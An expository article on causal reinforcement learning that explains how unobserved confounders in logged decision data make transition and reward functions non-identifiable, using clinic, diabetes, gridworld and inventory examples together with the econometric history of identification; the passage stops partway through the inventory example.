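# Identifying transition and reward functions from recorded data with unobserved confounders

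## Learning from recorded decisions when a common cause is hidden

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents choose a sequence of actions and try to collect as much reward as they can. In the textbook version, the agent learns by trial and error, but in medicine, pricing or robotics this is often too slow or too dangerous. The agent then has to start from a log of what somebody else did, such as hospital charts, sales histories or recordings of a robot under expert control, and work out what would happen if it took the actions itself.

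The inference fails when a variable missing from the log influenced both the action taken and what happened next. Statisticians call this variable an unobserved confounder. For example, if a doctor gives the stronger drug to patients who look frail but doesn't record their frailty, the charts will associate the stronger drug with worse outcomes, even if the drug helps everyone who takes it. Every entry in those charts may be accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the drug makes patients do badly.

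### Markov decision processes

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). Researchers have built one for type 2 diabetes from insurance claims, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) use this example in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* to show how confounding can arise. At each visit, the patient is in a state s, here a range of HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels. The doctor takes an action x, such as adding a drug. A reward y follows, a number scoring how well treatment is going, and by the next visit the patient is in a new state s′.

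Two functions describe the environment. The transition function T(s, x, s′) is the probability that action x in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, x) is the expected immediate reward. The Markov assumption is that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions carry no further information about the reward or the next state.

A policy π(x | s) is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the total reward it can expect to earn, usually with later rewards counted for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth 10. Value obeys a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

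V(s) = Σₓ π(x | s) [ R(s, x) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, x, s′) V(s′) ]

Anyone who knows the transition function T and the reward function R can compute the value of any policy without trying it and search for the best one, but most of the difficulty is in finding T and R.

An agent that chooses its own actions can estimate the transition and reward functions by counting. For example, it can take action x in state s many times and count how often s′ comes next. An agent that learns from records does the same calculation on data from another party's choices. That party's rule for choosing actions is the behaviour policy, and the policy the learner wants to evaluate or deploy is the target policy. The records are samples from the observational distribution, which is the distribution of trajectories (sequences of states, actions and rewards) under the behaviour policy. The learner wants to know the interventional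 distribution, which is the distribution of trajectories when it sets the actions itself.

### Structural causal models and do(x)

Ordinary probability notation has no symbol to distinguish these two distributions. Judea Pearl introduced one and defined its meaning using structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of background variables U, which are set outside the model and not recorded; variables V, which the model is meant to explain; functions that determine each variable in V from its direct causes; and a probability distribution over U. Drawing a value of U and applying the functions in order generates one case. Cases generated this way follow the observational distribution.

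The operator do(x) stands for setting an action from outside. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), Pearl defines it as replacing the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. *External Validity* (2015) traces the idea back to Haavelmo's work of 1943. In a graph of the model with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the operation removes every arrow pointing into X, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it. Conditioning, by contrast, leaves the graph unchanged and selects the cases in which X happened to equal x, and those cases may be unusual in other respects.

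A small example makes the gap concrete. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a clinic with two treatments for a chronic disease, X = 0 and X = 1. A patient's age U, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is uniformly distributed. The physicians give treatment 1 to everyone younger than 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest:

X = 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise X = 0

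The patient recovers (Y = 1) if U < 0.4 − ΔX

Here Δ is the harm done by treatment 1, which lies between 0 and 0.4, and we take it to be 0.2. Privacy rules keep age out of the data, so the learner sees only treatments and recoveries. The patients fall into four groups.

| Age U | Share of patients | Recorded treatment | Would recover with X = 0 | Would recover with X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 20% | 1 | Yes | Yes |
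| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | 1 | Yes | No |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40% | 1 | No | No |
| 0.8 and above | 20% | 0 | No | No |

If the learner gives everyone treatment 0, the first two groups recover, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.4. If it gives everyone treatment 1, only the first group recovers, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.2. The recovery rate is twice as high under treatment 0, and no patient does worse on it.

In the records, only the oldest fifth received treatment 0, and they would not have recovered on any treatment, so P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0. The other 80% received treatment 1 and a quarter of them recovered, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.25. The recorded rates therefore reverse the true ranking of the treatments. A learner that relies on them will prescribe treatment 1 to everybody and expect a recovery rate of 0.25, but the actual rate will be 0.2. The reversal occurs for every Δ in the allowed range, because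 the recorded rate for treatment 1 is 0.5 − 1.25Δ, which stays above zero, while the recorded rate for treatment 0 is always zero.

In this clinic, the learner would also be wrong to trust the physicians' judgement, even though they could see the patients' ages. The overall recovery rate under the physicians' decisions is 0.2, the same as when everybody gets treatment 1. Confounding requires only that the people who made the recorded decisions responded to the hidden variable, and they may have responded badly or in pursuit of some other goal.

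### The confounded MDP

The clinic has one decision and no state. To carry the problem over to sequences, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a confounded MDP, which is a structural causal model with the shape of an MDP. At each step t nature draws a hidden U_t. Three functions then do the work:

X_t = f_X(S_t, U_t), the behaviour policy

Y_t = f_Y(S_t, X_t, U_t), the reward

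S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, X_t, U_t), the next state

In the graph of a standard MDP, arrows run from the state S_t to the action X_t, the reward Y_t and the next state S_{t+1}, and from X_t to Y_t and S_{t+1}. The confounded version adds two dashed double-headed arrows, one between X_t and Y_t and the other between X_t and S_{t+1}. Each dashed arrow means that the two variables it joins share a hidden cause, in this case U_t.

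When the learner takes over, its policy π replaces f_X and both dashed arrows disappear. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) shows the recording and deployment graphs side by side. In the deployment graph, U_t still influences the reward and the next state, but the learner's action no longer varies with it, so U_t is ordinary noise to the learner.

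The consequence for transitions fits in two lines. Write P(u | s) for the distribution of the hidden variable among all cases in state s. Then

P(s′ | s, x) = Σᵤ P(s′ | s, x, u) P(u | s, x)

P(s′ | s, do(x)) = Σᵤ P(s′ | s, x, u) P(u | s)

Both lines average the same transition probabilities, P(s' | s, x, u), over the hidden variable u, but with different weights. Recorded transitions weight each value of u by its frequency among cases in state s where the behaviour policy π_b chose action x. The learner's own transitions weight it by its frequency among all cases in that state. By Bayes' rule, the first set of weights equals the second multiplied by π_b(x | s, u) / π_b(x | s), so the recorded data give too much weight to values of u that made the action more likely. Bruns-Smith and Zhou derive the same relation in reverse. Dividing out that ratio would recover the true transitions exactly,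 but computing it requires u, which was not recorded. The two lines agree if the behaviour policy ignores u, or if u has no effect on the next state.

Invented numbers for the diabetes case illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that half the patients with a certain HbA1c reading have impaired kidneys. Doctors give a drug to 80% of patients with healthy kidneys and 20% of those with impaired kidneys. With the drug, 90% of patients with healthy kidneys and 40% of those with impaired kidneys reach their sugar target by the next visit. Four-fifths of the treated patients then have healthy kidneys, and the recorded success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. A learner that gave the drug to everyone with that reading would get a success rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. In a sequential problem, the Bellman equation carries this error in the transition probability into the value of every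 state that can lead to that reading.

In general, no analysis of the same records, however clever, can tell 0.80 from 0.65. By the main theorem of *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, observational data are almost always not enough to answer interventional questions.

### Memoryless and trajectory-level confounders

In the definition above, U_t is drawn afresh at every step. Such a confounder is memoryless, meaning that, given the current state, it is independent of past confounders, states and actions. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a one-time accident during a course of treatment, which changes what the doctor does and how the patient fares. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) attributes the term to Kallus and Zhou (2020),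 and its own model also excludes hidden variables influenced by past actions.

The other extreme is a hidden variable that is drawn once, at the start of a trajectory, and never changes. Kausik and colleagues give the example of an unrecorded genetic condition and call such variables global confounders, though "trajectory-level confounders" is more descriptive. Their definition of a confounded MDP is broader than that of Li and colleagues because it lets the hidden variable change from step to step, but narrower because it allows confounding only of transitions and assumes that the reward depends on recorded quantities.

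When the learner acts under a memoryless confounder, it faces an ordinary MDP over the recorded states. The transition function is the second of the two lines above, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that it is the same for every policy that uses only recorded states. With a trajectory-level confounder, the current state no longer summarises the past. A patient's responses to the first three treatments, for example, give information about the genetic condition, and so about the response to the fourth. The best policy may then depend on the whole history, and the bias in estimates from the records can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

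Many real variables fall between the extremes, and where they fall depends partly on what else the records contain. Bruns-Smith and Zhou consider frailty, which persists for years. If the recorded state includes regular functional assessments that track frailty closely, the part that remains hidden may be nearly independent from one visit to the next. They doubt that the same could work for socioeconomic status, which medical records rarely track well.

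### The no-unobserved-confounding assumption

Most methods for learning from records assume the problem away, often without saying so. The assumption goes by several names in the literature, among them sequential ignorability and "no unmeasured confounder". Definition 13 in the introduction by Bareinboim and colleagues makes it exact. Let the learner's decisions be X₁, …, X_H, and let S_i be the states its policy will take into account when choosing X_i. The assumption holds if two conditions are true of every recorded action X_i:

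1. Every variable inside the model that directly influenced X_i belongs to the history, meaning the earlier actions X₁, …, X_{i−1} and the states S₁, …, S_i.
2. The background variables that influenced X_i are independent of the background variables behind every other variable in the model.

If the behaviour policy chose actions using only the history and its own independent randomness, then, given the history, the recorded action is independent of the later states and rewards that any fixed sequence of actions would have produced. In that case P(s′ | s, do(x)) = P(s′ | s, x), the same holds for rewards, and standard estimators apply.

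As written, the second condition is stricter than that purpose requires. A doctor's personal habit might affect the first and second prescriptions but have no other influence on the patient. This would make the background variables of the two actions dependent, which violates the condition, but it would not bias any estimate of what the drugs do. A hidden influence is harmful when it also directly affects a state or a reward.

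Whether the first condition holds depends on the learner as well as the data. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a two-stage treatment for alcohol dependence. A physician first chooses between behavioural therapy and medication, checks after two months whether the patient has responded, and then decides whether to combine the two. If the physician's choices depend only on the patient's condition and response, and the learner's policy takes both into account, the assumption holds. If the learner considers only policies that ignore the patient's condition, the assumption fails, even though the physician and patients are the same. An analyst can therefore create a confounder by dropping a column from the table.

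The second condition fails in the same example if a hidden trait of the patient affects both the physician's decisions and the outcome. In Bareinboim and colleagues' version, the trait makes abstinence more likely and the physician less likely to medicate. Patients without medication would then look better partly because they were already more likely to abstain.

Juliani and colleagues point out that this assumption is separate from coverage, which people sometimes confuse with it. Coverage requires the behaviour policy to take each action of interest with positive probability in each relevant state. In the clinic example, when age is missing from the data, both treatments occur often enough, at 20% and 80%, so coverage holds and the bias comes entirely from confounding. Adding age to the data removes the confounding, but coverage then fails because no patient under 0.8 received treatment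 0, so the data can't show its effect on the people it would help.

An agent that chooses its own actions can rule out a hidden common cause of its actions and their outcomes if it logs everything its policy responds to, because it knows that nothing else influenced its choices. Randomised experiments were originally meant to provide the same assurance. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, the statistician Ronald Fisher worried that farmers tended to apply pesticide to their best land, which made the pesticide look more effective than it was, so he assigned the treatment to plots at random.

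### How the assumption fails in practice

Medical records are the standard example of this problem. The diabetes model whose only state is HbA1c omits kidney function. Bruns-Smith and Zhou cite clinical guidelines that recommend different treatments depending on kidney function, and separate evidence that it affects how the disease progresses, so it plausibly influences both the treatment and the outcome, as a confounder does. They also mention factors that a chart is unlikely to record, such as a patient's passing distress or discomfort. Bareinboim and colleagues add a social example. If doctors prescribe a new drug mostly to patients with access to high-quality care, an analysis that omits access may attribute the benefits of that care to the drug. Outside medicine, a shop manager may change prices because the morning is unusually busy. The crowd also affects revenue, but the sales system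 doesn't record it.

These arguments rest on what clinicians and managers can see, and they don't establish how strong such effects are in any given data set. The missing variable can't be checked because it was not recorded. The effects should still be taken seriously, because experienced people would be unlikely to ignore relevant facts in front of them merely because the database has no field for them.

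In robotics and game playing, the mismatch often comes from sensors. A demonstrator in a laboratory may have had better instruments than the deployed machine will carry. Juliani and colleagues build a test case from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agent that generates the data sees all 11 dimensions of the robot's state, but the learner does not see the angle of the thigh joint. Without that angle, a standard learning algorithm performed less than half as well as it did with the full state. Adding the better-equipped agent's records through conservative Q-learning, a method designed to cope with poor coverage, did not close the gap.

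Li and colleagues use the video game Pong, where the mechanism is easier to see. Their demonstrator is a trained agent that sees the whole screen and plays optimally. The learner studies recordings in which a mask hides the opponent and the score. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and cannot return it. Shots to the centre therefore nearly always win in the recordings, and a learner that copies them without seeing the opponent will also hit to the centre when the opponent can easily return the ball.

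Two versions of the deep Q-network, a widely used learning algorithm, failed to find an effective policy from these recordings. Confounding may not explain the failure, because a third network, which learned by playing the masked game and so had no confounded data, also failed. Hiding the opponent handicaps a learner whatever data it trains on. The Hopper comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confounding either, since the restricted view alone accounts for the halved performance.

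## What it means for transitions and rewards to be identifiable

The learners in the Pong and Hopper experiments could have failed for several reasons at once, and fixing one problem often doesn't fix another. A learner with too few recordings needs more, but more recordings of the same sort don't help if the recordings would be exactly the same under two different accounts of what an action does. In that case the effect of the action is not identifiable, a term from econometrics with an exact definition.

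### The definition

The definition needs a class of models that the learner is willing to consider, a kind of data, and a target quantity Q. For each model M in the class, let P(M) be the probability distribution of the data that M generates, and let Q(M) be the value of the target in M. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls Q identifiable if, for any two models M₁ and M₂ in the class,

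P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

In the clinic with two treatments, the class might contain every structural causal model with a hidden cause, two treatments and two outcomes. The data are the recorded treatments and recoveries, and the target is the recovery rate if everyone gets treatment 0. When age is the hidden cause, that rate is 0.4. But the same records could come from a clinic where nobody would recover with treatment 0, so the target is not identifiable.

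Identifiability does not depend on sample size. It is defined in terms of the full distribution P(M), which a finite log can only approximate. If Q cannot be determined from P(M), it cannot be determined from any number of records either.

It also follows that no estimator of Q is consistent for every model in the class. Suppose M₁ and M₂ generate the same data distribution, but Q is 0.4 in M₁ and 0 in M₂. An estimator is a function of the records, so at every sample size its output has the same distribution in both models. If it converges to 0.4 under M₁, it also converges to 0.4 under M₂, where Q is 0. An estimator can still be consistent in one of the models. For example, an estimator that outputs 0.4 regardless of the data is consistent in M₁.

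### Identifiable quantities can still be hard to estimate

A parameter can be identifiable even when it has no consistent estimator. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (Hennig, 2021) gives the example of a sequence of normally distributed measurements in which every pair has the same correlation ρ. Such a sequence looks like independent noise plus one random shift common to all the measurements. Different values of ρ give the sequence different distributions, so ρ is identifiable. But one sequence contains only one draw of the shift, however long it runs, and Hennig proves that no consistent estimator of ρ exists. Independent repetitions of the whole sequence would solve the problem. A log of one very long trajectory with a trajectory-level confounder has the same problem, because it contains only one draw of the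 hidden variable.

A learner's data and assumptions must at least make a quantity identifiable, but a good estimate may require much more, because the answer can also be unstable. *What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) shows that if a quantity is identifiable, some rule recovers it from the exact data distribution, but a tiny change in the distribution may make the rule's answer jump. For example, if doctors give a drug to only one patient in 10,000, shifting one ten-thousandth of the total probability can move the drug's recorded success rate from 0 to 1. *Identifiability and Consistent Estimability in Econometric Models* (Seifert and Deistler, 1978) gives conditions under which identifiability and consistent estimation coincide almost everywhere, but those conditions need to be checked case by case.

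### From supply and demand to causal effects

The name comes from Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, whose first example is a market for a single good. Each period's price p and quantity q lie where a demand line crosses a supply line, and unobserved shocks u and v shift the two lines:

q + αp + ε = u (demand)

q + γp + η = v (supply)

Price plays the role of a recorded action here, since an unobserved shift in demand moves both the price and the quantity sold. The economist observes only p and q and wants to estimate α, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. Koopmans imagines a prankster who adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and presents the sum as the demand equation. If α = 1 and γ = −1, the fake equation has a price coefficient of 1/3, so demand appears to respond a third as strongly as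 it does. Any prices and quantities that satisfy both true equations also satisfy their weighted sum, so no number of observations can distinguish the fake equation from the true demand equation.

Suppose the good is a crop, and the economist knows that rainfall affects supply but has no direct effect on demand. Mixing the supply equation into the demand equation would then bring in rainfall, which doesn't belong there. This makes the demand equation identifiable, but not the supply equation, which could still be mixed with the demand equation undetected. If rainfall doesn't affect supply, neither equation is identifiable.

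*The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersøl, 1950) gives a general definition of identification. A structure is a complete account of how the data arise, and a model is a set of structures. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables. A model identifies a parameter in a given structure if the parameter has the same value in every equivalent structure in the model. The definition refers to a given structure because whether a parameter is identified can depend on which structure is true, as in the rainfall example. Pearl's definition requires the parameter to be identified in every structure in the model, which Koopmans and Reiersøl call uniform identifiability.

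Every extra assumption removes structures from the model, so with enough assumptions anything becomes identifiable. Koopmans and Reiersøl therefore insist that researchers base a model on what they already know about the phenomenon rather than on a wish to identify the quantity that interests them.

The economist Charles Manski's work centres on the distinction between identification and statistical inference. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992), he argues that larger samples would add precision to the conclusions social scientists already draw, but that new kinds of conclusion require new knowledge of the population or data collected in a different way. He also shows, in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022), that identification analysis can set an upper bound on how well any decision rule performs with a finite sample, because no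 such sample is as informative as the distribution it is drawn from.

In the economists' examples, the target was usually a coefficient in an equation of known form. An effect such as P(y | do(x)) is defined as the distribution that results from altering the model, so it needn't correspond to any coefficient. Pearl therefore compares whole models, and his definition of identifiability applies whatever the form of their equations. This suits a confounded MDP, where the learner rarely knows the functions that produce rewards and next states.

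### Four targets in a confounded MDP

Let the class be all confounded MDPs with a memoryless confounder and given finite sets of states and actions, and let the data be the observational distribution. Identifiability then depends on which quantity the learner wants to know.

The observed conditionals, P(s′ | s, x) and E[Y | s, x], are identifiable for every state-action pair that the log covers. Anyone who knows the observational distribution can calculate them by division. Standard learning algorithms estimate these quantities, and do so well with enough data.

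The interventional transition function, T(s, x, s′) = P(s′ | s, do(x)), is not identifiable in this class, because models with the same observed conditionals can have different hidden variables. It becomes identifiable if the learner can restrict the class to models in which T equals the observed conditional. Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, call this equality, together with the matching one for rewards, causal consistency. It fails in their windy gridworld, where the wind changes at every step and can push an agent one square further. The behaviour policy senses the wind, and when it blows south in the top-left corner, the agent moves right and lands one square to the right and one down. A learner that can't sense the wind will see in the recorded data that moving right from the corner tends to end in a diagonal step, although the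 same move with no wind would take the agent straight along the edge. In their simulation, three standard methods gave wrong values for a policy that ignores the wind.

The interventional reward function, R(s, x) = E[Y | s, do(x)], can be identifiable when T is not. In the gridworld, every step has a reward of -1 whatever the wind does. A learner that knows this rule already has the reward function, so all its errors come from the transitions. Conversely, if a busy morning at the shop has no effect on the next day's trade, only the reward estimates are biased.

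A policy's value depends on T and R over many steps, so in general it is not identifiable either. With a trajectory-level confounder, T(s, x, s′) is not well defined, but a policy's value is still well defined as the average return from running the policy.

### The behaviour policy's own value

The behaviour policy is an exception because its value can be estimated despite the confounding. The log consists of trajectories that this policy produced, so their average return estimates its value directly, as Zhang and Bareinboim note for learning from one's own policy. The hidden variable may have influenced every action, but it would have the same influence if the behaviour policy continued. This estimate does not require T or R, and it works for both memoryless and trajectory-level confounders, provided that the recorded trajectories are long enough to contain the rewards that matter.

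With a memoryless confounder, the Bellman equation gives the correct value for the policy that generated the data, even when the learner uses observed conditionals in it. In the clinic, weighting the two recorded recovery rates by how often the physicians chose each treatment gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.2, which is the physicians' recovery rate. This works because each biased rate is correct for the patients who received that treatment, and under the physicians' policy the same kinds of patient continue to receive it.

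The result applies only to the physicians' actual policy, including how it responded to the hidden variable. A learner that gave treatment 1 to a random 80% of patients would match how often the physicians chose each treatment, but not their policy. Its recovery rate would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24. This is higher than the physicians' rate in this clinic, though random choice would do worse than the physicians in a clinic with better ones.

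### Values and best actions without the full dynamics

Some quantities can be identifiable even when the full model is not. In Koopmans's market, if demand depends on income this year and last year, and supply depends on neither, the ratio of the two income effects is identifiable even though the effect of price on demand is not. A learner likewise may not need all of T and R, because the value of a policy depends on them only at the states it reaches and the actions it takes there. If two possible next states are worth the same, the learner doesn't need to know which is more likely. And if a hospital automates the decision in one state and leaves the others to its physicians, then with a memoryless confounder it needs the interventional dynamics for that state alone. For the other states, it can estimate from the log what happens when physicians decide.

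In a one-step problem, the records alone can never prove that an action A is strictly better than an action B. Suppose that each patient either recovers or doesn't. It is always possible that B would have cured everyone who received A, and that A would have cured nobody who received something else. B would then cure at least as many patients as A. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) describes two models of a one-step problem that generate identical records but have different best actions.

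An assumption about the direction of the bias can be enough to determine which action is better while leaving the size of the effect unknown. Suppose doctors give a stronger drug to frailer patients, and frail patients do worse on either drug. The stronger drug's recorded success rate is then lower than it would be if every patient took it, and the weaker drug's is higher. If the recorded rates are 70% for the stronger drug and 60% for the weaker one, the true rates are at least 70% and at most 60%, so the stronger drug is better even though neither rate is identifiable.

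Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examine the question with missing coverage in place of confounding. They study ICU-Sepsis, a simulated treatment problem that other researchers built from intensive-care records. It has 713 states and 25 actions, but the records support estimates for only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-action pairs. The benchmark fills in the rest using an assumed rule, and the choice of rule can greatly change a policy's value. A policy that picks treatments at random has a value of 0.78 if untried actions behave like the average of the tried ones, and 0.01 if they always kill the patient.

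However, the invented numbers do not affect the value of policies that avoid untried actions. The best such policy is worth 0.875 and another is worth 0.803 no matter how the gaps are filled, so the first is certainly better even though 87% of the dynamics are unknown. Without further assumptions, Alif and colleagues could settle only 6.6% of comparisons in which at least one policy might take an untried action. They could not show that the 0.875 policy beats random treatment, because random treatment can include untried actions, which might be very good. All these results assume that the benchmark's supported estimates are correct, so they do not address confounding in the hospital records behind those estimates.

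### Other problems that look similar

Pace and colleagues divide the errors in learning from recorded data into statistical errors, which shrink as data accumulate, and structural biases, which do not. They count missing coverage, an unsuitable model class and confounding as structural biases. The table also includes two problems that people easily mistake for confounding: partial observability, where the learner can't see the whole state, and the ambiguity of rewards inferred from behaviour.

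| Problem | Test case | Do more records of the same kind help? | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved confounding | Doctors favour patients with healthy kidneys and don't record kidney function. The log shows 80% success, but treating everyone would give 65%. | No | Record kidney function, randomise the drug, or defend an assumption that removes the bias |
| Sampling noise | A coin picks the treatment, and 6 of the first 10 treated patients recover when the true rate is 40%. | Yes | More records |
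| Missing coverage | Doctors never withhold insulin from patients with very high blood sugar. | No, if doctors keep to the same policy | Records of someone taking the missing action, or an assumption that supports extrapolation |
| Wrong function class | The learner fits a straight line to a drug whose benefit rises with the dose and then falls. | No | A more flexible model |
| Partial observability without confounding | A coin picks the drug, and nobody records kidney function. The log shows 65% success, the rate the learner would get. | Yes, for estimating the drug's effect | Memory of past states and actions, or a better sensor, to choose more wisely |
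| Reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning | A log shows a driver's every move but no rewards, and two reward functions make those moves optimal. | No | Record the rewards, or watch the driver where actions have different consequences |

Missing coverage is itself a failure of identifiability, and it leaves a visible gap in the log. Manski points out that two models can agree wherever there are data and disagree everywhere else, with no empirical way to choose between them. A wrong function class is easier to detect where there are data, because its predictions don't match the observed outcomes. Confounding can be present even when the log has no gaps and the model's predictions match the outcomes. In the diabetes example, the log contains plenty of treated and untreated patients, and a model that predicts 80% success will be right about new charts from the same doctors, so its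 error appears only when somebody changes how the drug is assigned.

Partial observability is the hardest of these to tell apart from confounding, since a variable is missing in both cases. The difference is whether the behaviour policy's actions depended on that variable. If a coin flip decided who got the drug, patients with healthy and impaired kidneys were equally likely to get it, and the recorded 65% is correct for a learner that can't observe kidney function. Over several visits, the learner can do better by conditioning on the recorded history as well as the latest reading.

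### Reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer from an expert's behaviour the reward function that the expert was maximising. The learner usually knows the transition function but never sees a reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the problem ill-posed because many reward functions make the same policy optimal.

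The best-known source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state and replace the reward R with

R′(s, x, s′) = R(s, x, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

After discounting, the γΦ(s′) added at one step of a trajectory cancels the −Φ(s′) added at the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the same policy remains optimal.

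*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) measures how much remains undetermined when the expert also gets a bonus for randomness. Such an expert takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so its policy reveals more than a list of best actions would. Even so, for any value function v that one cares to invent, exactly one reward function produces both v and the observed policy π. With a bonus of standard size, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for it, which for a policy that doesn't change over time becomes

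R(s, x) = log π(x | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s, x, s′) v(s′)

With 10 states and 4 actions, 40 rewards are unknown. The policy supplies 30 independent numbers, which leaves the 10 values of v free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions.

This ambiguity remains even if there are no hidden variables and the learner watches the expert forever. It is less harmful than confounding in one respect, because the expert's policy is optimal under every reward function in the set as long as the dynamics stay the same. The formula for R contains T, so if the dynamics change, those reward functions may have different optimal actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also proves that two reward functions can have the same optimal actions and still rank other policies differently,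 so comparisons among inferior policies can be wrong. With confounded records, by contrast, the best action may differ between candidate models even in the environment that produced the log.

A change of dynamics can also help identify the reward function. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that an expert's optimal policies in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant. The method fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same false reward. Other kinds of evidence about rewards may also narrow the set of possible reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) follows Manski in describing what each data source leaves undetermined,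 whereas earlier researchers often added assumptions until only one reward function remained.

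## Why the records fit more than one set of dynamics

We can prove that a transition or reward function is not identifiable by finding two models that generate the same records but differ in what an action does. Such pairs are easy to build for a confounded MDP because each log entry gives only the outcome of the action taken, not the outcome another action would have had in the same case.

### The part of the average that is missing from the log

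The learner needs to estimate P(y | s, do(x)), the probability of an outcome y, such as a patient reaching the blood sugar target, if it takes action x whenever it is in state s. Let y_x be the event that a particular case would end in y if its action were set to x. A structural causal model determines whether y_x is true of a case, even one that received a different action, by keeping the hidden variables at their values for that case, replacing the mechanism that chose the action with x, and computing the outcome.

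The argument has four steps.

1. If the learner takes x in every case, the outcome is y in exactly the cases where y_x is true. So P(y | s, do(x)) is the proportion of all cases in s where y_x is true.
2. The behaviour policy chose x in some of these cases and another action in the rest. The overall proportion is the average of the proportions in the two groups, weighted by their sizes.
3. In the group that received x, y_x is true exactly when the recorded outcome is y, because setting an action to the value it already had changes nothing. The proportion in this group is therefore the recorded rate, P(y | s, x).
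4. In the group that received another action, nobody observed what x would have done.

Together they give

P(y | s, do(x)) = P(x | s) P(y | s, x) + (1 − P(x | s)) P(y_x | s, action not x)

A large enough log determines everything on the right-hand side except the last factor. That factor concerns outcomes that never happened, so the data are consistent with any value from 0 to 1.

In the diabetes example, half the patients got the drug and 80% of them reached the target. Most of the untreated patients had impaired kidneys, and only 50% of them would have reached it with the drug. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65, which is the rate the learner would get by treating everyone. An analyst with only the charts can work out that half the patients were treated and that 80% of those reached the target, but not the 50%. The rate from treating everyone would be 0.80 if the untreated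 patients would have responded as well as the treated ones, and 0.40 if none of them would have responded.

The same formula holds for transitions, with the next state s′ in place of y. The last factor is then a probability for each possible next state, and these probabilities need only add up to 1.

The factor is free, and not merely unknown, only if each value it might take has a model that fits the records. Suppose every patient arrives with a sealed card listing the outcome of every available action. The doctor picks an action, and the matching line goes into the chart. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that any structural causal model can be put in this form, with the card as the hidden variable. Rewriting the other lines changes the actions' effects but leaves every chart the same.

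The exception is when the behaviour policy always takes x in state s. The second group is then empty and its weight, 1 − P(x | s), is zero, so the records give the effect of x in s exactly, although they contain nothing about the other actions there. The ambiguity is also small when the policy almost always takes x. If doctors give a drug to 99% of patients in some state, the other 1% can change the answer by at most 0.01. The ambiguity about an action is greatest where the behaviour policy seldom chose it, and those are often the actions that matter for improving on that policy.

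### An inventory with two explanations

Bareinboim and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A shop's inventory is either full (S = 1) or empty (S = 0). Each day the manager either orders goods (X = 1) or doesn't (X = 0), and the shop either makes a profit (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0). Three hidden variables, drawn independently each day, also affect what happens: an operating error (U₁), with probability 0.9, and shocks to demand (U₂) and prices (U₃), each with probability 0.1.

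Write A ∨ B for "A or B", A ∧ B for "A and B", and A ⊕ B for "exactly one of A and B". The shop then works as follows:

X = S ⊕ U₁ (the manager's order)

Y = S ⊕ X ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₃ (the profit)

S′ = (S ∨ X) ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂ (tomorrow's inventory)

The error U₁ appears in all three lines, which makes it a memoryless confounder. It occurs on nine days out of ten, so the manager orders on most days when the inventory is empty and on few days when it is full. These numbers are unrealistic, but they make the arithmetic easy.

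In the records, the order always includes the error, since X = S ⊕ U₁. Therefore S ⊕ X = U₁, and the error cancels out of the profit line, leaving Y = U₁ ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₃ = U₃. Average profit in the records is therefore 0.1 for every combination of inventory and order. The same substitution turns the last line into S′ = (S ∧ X) ⊕ U₂.

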